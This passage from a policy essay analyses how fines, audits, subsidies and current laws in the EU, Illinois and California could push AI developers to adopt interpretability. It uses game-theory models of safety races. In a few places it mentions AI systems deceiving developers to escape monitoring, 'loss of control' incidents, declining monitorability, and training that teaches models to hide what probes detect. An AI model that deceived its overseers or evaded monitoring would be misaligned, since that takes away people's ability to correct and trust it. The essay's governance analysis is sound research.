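Neither law requires developers to use interpretability or to report on it specifically. California's law can make interpretability work binding indirectly, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer writes an interpretability audit into its framework, skipping the audit becomes a violation. A developer that leaves interpretability out has no such duty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, is organised around risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which a company can address with many methods besides interpretability.

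Regulators may still learn things that voluntary reports would leave out. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer has more reason to keep its promises if a state can compare them with a record of its incidents.

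### Secrets, selection and gaming

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. For some tests, cryptography can largely remove this risk. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested Gemini using encrypted prompts and model weights inside a secure part of Google's computers. Google never saw the prompts, and AVERI never saw the weights. But AVERI gave its results only to Google and published no safety score, so the test provided no one else with assurance about Gemini's safety. An embedded evaluator who studies training decisions needs to see more confidential information than this. Anthropic says it would generally share details of its architectures when they are highly relevant to a risk, but warns that these details could easily leak.

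Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. A developer that runs five independent audits and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of publishing a pass. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a sceptic, praised Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for the amount of bad news it contained, on the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A fixed list of indicators would make gaps easier to notice, and an evaluator with access to all the audits could count them. Timing can also affect what readers learn. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole, but readers should still learn how the model performed before the fix.

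A published score also gives developers something to train for. Rewarding a model for legible reasoning could make that reasoning misleading, as described earlier, and training it against a probe could hide what the probe is meant to detect. Davies and Bearman try to reduce gaming by specifying what developers should report but not which tests they should use. However, letting developers choose their own tests worsens another problem Davies and Bearman raise, which is that results from different tests can't be compared. An outside body could address both problems by giving every developer the same tests, keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly.

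Reports may also reveal who is ahead. Redwood's reports would cover prototypes, so an unusual depth could alert rivals to a new method months before its release. In some of the models described earlier, developers take more risks when they learn the race is close. An evaluator could reveal less by publishing only a range, or only whether every model stayed within an agreed limit. Waiting six months to publish would also protect a lead, but a rival deciding whether to delay its next release needs to know what the developer is doing now.

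### What Astra's release says about reputation

OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway. The report drew wide criticism, and Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman for a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The case supports their conclusion. However, OpenAI also argued that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, so it may have thought the release was justified regardless of the criticism.

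Disclosure still let outsiders see that monitorability was falling and respond. Within two weeks, both Redwood and two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, had published proposals for protecting monitorability. Shah and Dragan want developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make their models harder to monitor.

The criticism could also discourage disclosure. Critics blamed OpenAI for a decline that a more secretive company could have hidden, so voluntary reporting, like the safety measures themselves, may put a developer at a disadvantage that its competitors don't share. Google still disclosed Argon's decline in October, after the criticism of OpenAI.

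## Legal mandates, penalties and subsidies

A legal duty applies to every developer in a market, so a developer no longer gives its rivals an advantage by being careful. It also avoids the antitrust problem, because developers can follow the same rule without making an agreement with each other. A law's effect on their behavior depends on the penalty they expect and on how precisely the law defines their obligations.

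### How large a fine has to be

A legal fine works like the contract penalties described earlier, except that a developer can't avoid it by refusing to sign. If a developer that skips a safety measure pays a fine *F* with probability *q*, adopting the measure is the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma when *qF* > 1.

With a fine of 2, the outcome depends on detection. Adopting pays 3 if the rival adopts and 0 if it skips, compared with these payoffs for skipping:

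| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Skip, rival adopts | Skip, rival skips | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.8 | Adopt |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 0 | Neither |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Skip |

When detection is weak, both developers skip the measure and accept the risk of a fine. With a 25% chance of detection, each developer's expected payoff is 0.5, down from 1 without the law, and no model becomes safer. At that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed 4 to change their choice.

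Inspectors can also wrongly penalise a developer that adopted the measure. If this happens with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > 1. A fine of 2 is enough if inspectors catch 75% of developers that skip the measure and never penalise one that adopts it. If they also penalise 30% of those that adopt it, the left side falls to 0.9 and skipping is again the better choice for the developer. Wrongful penalties are a concern for interpretability because inspectors have no accepted standard for deciding whether a developer has understood its model.

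### Requiring a technique, a result or a process

A law that names a technique is the easiest to enforce. If it required developers to analyse every new model with sparse autoencoders, an inspector could check their records. But developers could comply without learning anything useful, and the technique might turn out to be a poor one. A law passed in 2024 could have committed developers to sparse autoencoders a year before Google DeepMind's researchers found that simple probes detected harmful intent better.

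Mandating a specific technique makes more sense for design choices. For example, a law could limit opaque serial depth, which Redwood wants developers to report and which evaluators can calculate from a model's architecture. The limit would preserve some need for written reasoning but would not guarantee that the reasoning was honest.

A law could instead require a result, such as finding at least 80% of the flaws that an independent team had planted in a copy of the model. Developers could use whatever methods worked best, including ones that don't look inside the model. But the result is hard to measure reliably. With 20 planted flaws, an audit would have to find at least 16 to pass. If each flaw is an independent test, an audit method that finds 80% of flaws on average would fail 37% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would reduce the failure rate to 9%, but a method that finds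 only 60% on average would then pass one time in four.

Planting more flaws would make the test more precise and more expensive. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. A pass would usefully show that an audit could detect certain kinds of fault, but it would not show that anyone understood the model. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US standards agency, NIST, could develop common metrics for interpretability, but concedes that this may be premature.

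A process rule requires a developer to write a safety plan, follow it and perhaps let an outsider check that it was followed. An auditor can check compliance without deciding what it means to understand a model. If the plan promises circuit tracing on every action that a monitor flags as deceptive, the auditor can compare the flagged actions with the tracing records. However, a developer can comply with the rule by writing a plan that promises very little.

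For now, lawmakers could most easily combine a process rule with compulsory reporting of results. Developers would have to test their audits on planted flaws and publish which ones the audits missed, but no pass mark would apply until researchers knew which scores predicted safer models. Delaney and colleagues similarly advise governments to build the means of verifying monitorability before deciding whether to require it, because this would be worth doing whatever the size of the monitorability tax.

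### When regulation helps and when it harms

Even a well-enforced rule can do harm if the danger it prevents is small. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race between developers to find out when this happens. A developer that always takes precautions needs *W* rounds to finish. One that never takes them is *s* times as fast, but loses everything with probability *p*. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which developers split if they tie. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

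If the prize is large and close, the costs and earnings of each round hardly matter. A developer's average payoff per round, as a multiple of *B*/*W*, is then:

| Developer's strategy | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But safety spreads by imitation only if it also earns more on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2), or

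*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Regulation helps when developers would all do better if everyone were safe but they end up unsafe anyway. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers are better off taking the risk, and a rule that slows them down makes them worse off. Above 78%, they become safe without a rule.

The table also shows that this middle range contains two different games. At a risk of 50%, a developer facing a safe rival gets 0.75 for being unsafe and 0.5 for staying safe, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and need a penalty. At 70%, being unsafe gets it only 0.45, so each developer would stay safe if it trusted the other to, and verified disclosure might be enough without a penalty.

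Adding competitors widens the range in which regulation helps, because an unsafe developer becomes more likely to win. But when the prize is far off, earnings from each round's products matter most, and if the risk is also low, developers may be more careful than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage faster development.

Detection is also a weaker deterrent when the prize is close. In the model, an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its product earnings for that round. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 a round from products and, if it avoids disaster, an average of 150 a round from the prize. Losing the 2.4 barely deters it. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 a round, so losing product earnings becomes a severe punishment. A fine based on current sales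 could therefore be too small to matter to a developer that expects an enormous prize soon.

The model gives a good reason to require safety measures that slow development only slightly. If skipping a probe made a developer only 5% faster, developers would be better off all using it whenever it removed a risk above about 5%. A six-week audit that slows a developer much more would have to remove a larger risk to be justified. These thresholds include only developers' gains and losses. Including harm to the public would justify regulation at lower risks.

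Regulators would struggle to tell which range applied, since nobody knows *p*. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this line of research, points out that data on a technology's risks are scarce early in its development, when regulators have to choose a policy. Punishing every unsafe developer can then block beneficial innovation.

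Rewards for safety may be less likely than punishments to suppress useful innovation. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can either slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, but who slow their own work somewhat by doing so. Punishment could make developers safer but could also suppress useful innovation, while in several scenarios rewards led to safe choices and faster development. The developers themselves hand out these rewards and punishments, for example by sharing knowledge or refusing to, so the results apply only loosely to government fines and grants.

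### What current laws require

None of the main laws in Europe or the United States makes interpretability compulsory by name.

| Law or code | Force | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding for the most advanced general-purpose models | Names no interpretability method, but evaluations must reflect the state of the art |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Transparency into the chain of thought is one possible safeguard |
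| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | No specific duty, but developers must follow their own published plans |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | No compulsory use |
| California AB 1405 | Registry and standards for AI auditors | Does not tell developers which tools to use |

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Their developers must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission says the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice is relevant only to this small group of developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act.

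A developer that signs the Code must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead. According to the law firm Kennedys, it must also be able to justify that decision. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering training data, releasing a model in stages and transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as examples of suitable safeguards. A developer could therefore choose the first two and let its model's reasoning become unreadable, provided it could still justify accepting the remaining risk.

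The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) could become more demanding without a change to its text. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean using "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If interpretability audits became the best available way to find hidden objectives, signatories would find it harder to defend relying on behavioural tests alone.

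Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent annual audits, and it is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies this requirement to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From January 2028, these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.

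The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish the report but can redact material such as trade secrets. This audit examines the company's compliance, unlike the six-week audit of a model in the earlier examples. An auditor in Illinois would check whether the company had carried out an interpretability analysis it had promised, but would not have to repeat the analysis or judge whether anyone understood the model.

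The Act could also affect interpretability by requiring a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If developers came to regard interpretability audits as normal practice, a framework that omitted them would be conspicuous.

Companies must also report certain incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Interpretability tools could reveal such deception. A developer without them might never learn enough to have to report it, so the rule could slightly discourage developers from looking for it.

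The fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with what a developer might gain by breaking the rules. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had written its six-week model audit into its framework. If its rival released a model without waiting, skipping the audit would leave the developer $12 million better off before the fine, so even certain detection would not make the audit worthwhile. The fine would help more if the developer was unsure what its rival would do. Without a fine, the audit would be worthwhile only if the chance of the rival waiting was above 50%. A certain fine of $1 million would lower that threshold to 46%, and one of $3 million would lower it to 38%.

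European fines can be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, so a chance of paying it above 2% would outweigh a $12 million gain. But the Commission would have to show that skipping an interpretability audit breached a general duty to evaluate the model or reduce its risks, which is harder than showing that a company broke an explicit promise.

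California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

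These laws could still make interpretability easier to require later. Before SB 813 passed, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said the bill would convene working groups to help identify safety standards. An earlier version, described in June by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have gone further by having a commission write both minimum standards, based on existing law, and advanced standards that reflected emerging best practice. An advanced standard for finding planted flaws would have given developers a way to prove they did more than the law required.

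As described, neither the voluntary White House Accord nor the information-sharing proposal by Senators Banks and Schiff would require developers to use interpretability. Illinois has prepared for a stricter federal law. A developer could satisfy the state's Act by complying with a federal law that the state had designated as equivalent, if that law also required independent audits.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

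Governments can also pay developers to adopt safety measures. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment of more than 1 for adopting a measure works as well as an expected fine of more than 1 for not adopting it. Someone still has to verify that the developer adopted the measure, and the government also pays developers that would have adopted it anyway.

A subsidy that covers a safety measure's direct cost may not be enough to persuade a developer to adopt it. In the hypothetical model audit, auditing leaves the developer $12 million worse off if a rival goes ahead without waiting. The audit's direct cost is also $12 million, so a grant covering all of it would only make the developer indifferent between auditing and skipping the audit.

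A less direct subsidy would lower the price of the computing power that developers use for both safety and capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied its effects with two equations:

*p* = *BX*ₚ^β and *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ)

Here *p* is a system's performance, *s* is the odds that its developer does not cause a disaster, and the *X*'s are the computing power devoted to performance and to safety. *A* and *B* measure how productively the developer uses that power, while α and β measure how quickly the returns grow. The higher θ is, the harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

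If a developer doubles both kinds of computing power, its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 3 to 1, a 75% chance of safety. The chance falls to 68% if θ is 2 and rises to 78% if θ is 0.5. Developers can also change how they divide their computing power, so Jensen and colleagues solved for the choices that two identical competitors would settle on. They found that cheaper computing power still makes AI more dangerous when θ is above α/β and safer when it is below.

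A very large discount for only one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the developer gains nothing from higher performance except a better chance of winning. Such a discount also creates something close to a monopoly. A smaller discount can make everyone less safe by increasing the pressure on the other developer. In one example with a steep trade-off between safety and performance, halving the price for either developer or for both was worse than doing nothing.

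Helping the more cautious developer can backfire in the same way. Jensen and colleagues first defined caution as believing that safety is hard to achieve. Favouring the cautious developer was then reliably better than favouring its rival only if their beliefs differed greatly and only the winner could cause a disaster. When caution instead meant expecting greater losses from a disaster, favouring the less cautious developer was often better. The advantage reduced the pressure on that developer to cut corners, and its more cautious rival was less inclined to respond by cutting them. They checked these claims by computer at many values but did not prove them, so exceptions may exist.

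These findings are a reason to tie subsidies to safety work. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing power. The contract would also have to prevent the developer from cutting its own safety spending. Otherwise, a company that already spends $20 million on interpretability and receives $15 million in credits for it could cut its own contribution to $5 million and spend the other $15 million on a faster training run.

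### Public funding and procurement

Public research lowers the cost of adoption for all developers without favouring one of them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes grants, prizes, research tax credits and advance market commitments for interpretability. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a tool if someone develops one that meets its requirements. A prize for finding planted flaws would be easier to define than one for understanding a model.

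The Federation also recommends agreements under which agencies look for national security weaknesses in AI systems and interpretability researchers work on fixing them. Agencies know which failures would matter most to them, and developers have the models. Such agreements could also generate evidence that buyers and lawmakers lack about whether interpretability finds faults that ordinary testing misses.

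The Federation wants agencies that buy AI to count a poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque system costs $100 million and an interpretable one $108 million. If the agency expects undiagnosed faults to cost it $15 million with the opaque system and $4 million with the interpretable one, the interpretable system is $3 million cheaper in total. Its developer would gain a sale by adopting interpretability, whatever its rivals did.

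Rewarding interpretability through procurement requires an agency to estimate how much it reduces the cost of faults, and the agency could easily reward an impressive demonstration instead. Procurement also affects only developers that want government contracts. A contract is more likely to encourage a developer to use probes or explain individual failures than to delay a major release, unless it is worth more than the customers the developer might lose by waiting.

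### Objections to mandates

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, so critics who see pacing as regulatory capture could say the same of mandates. But the law requires audits only above a revenue threshold, and a start-up can grow considerably before reaching it, which makes it less likely that the two companies wanted to keep out newcomers.

Established developers could also benefit more subtly, by keeping the rules weak. Under the Illinois law, each company writes its own framework, and the industry largely decides what counts as a consensus practice. If the leading developers never agree that interpretability audits are necessary, the law will put little pressure on any of them to conduct such audits. A public body that set minimum contents for frameworks would reduce the industry's influence, especially if it consulted researchers who did not depend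 on the companies for funding.

Token compliance is a greater danger for interpretability than for most safety measures, because a developer can run a tool that has little chance of finding anything. The Illinois Act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and bars the company from tying their pay to the results. It also penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company still chooses its auditor, and the Act does not require figures on the flaws a tool misses, which would expose token compliance.

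Rules can also become outdated quickly in a field where the extra computing a safeguard needs can fall from 24% to 1% within about a year. Rules that require a process hold up better than rules that name a technique. Illinois requires companies to review their frameworks every year, and from 2029 a state agency will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the Act. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more likely to become outdated. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law until legislators change the threshold.

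Fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million but 0.025% for one that earned $20 billion. In Illinois, frontier developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from the framework and the annual audit, but they must still publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents.

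Exempting smaller firms may not reduce safety much if the largest ones influence the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated Han and colleagues' race in networks where a few developers had far more connections than the others (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020). Unsafe behaviour was less common than in networks where everyone had a similar number of connections, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by targeting a few developers. Their networks had at least 100 members, far more than the number of companies training frontier models. A rule for the largest developers would cover most of that market directly, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.
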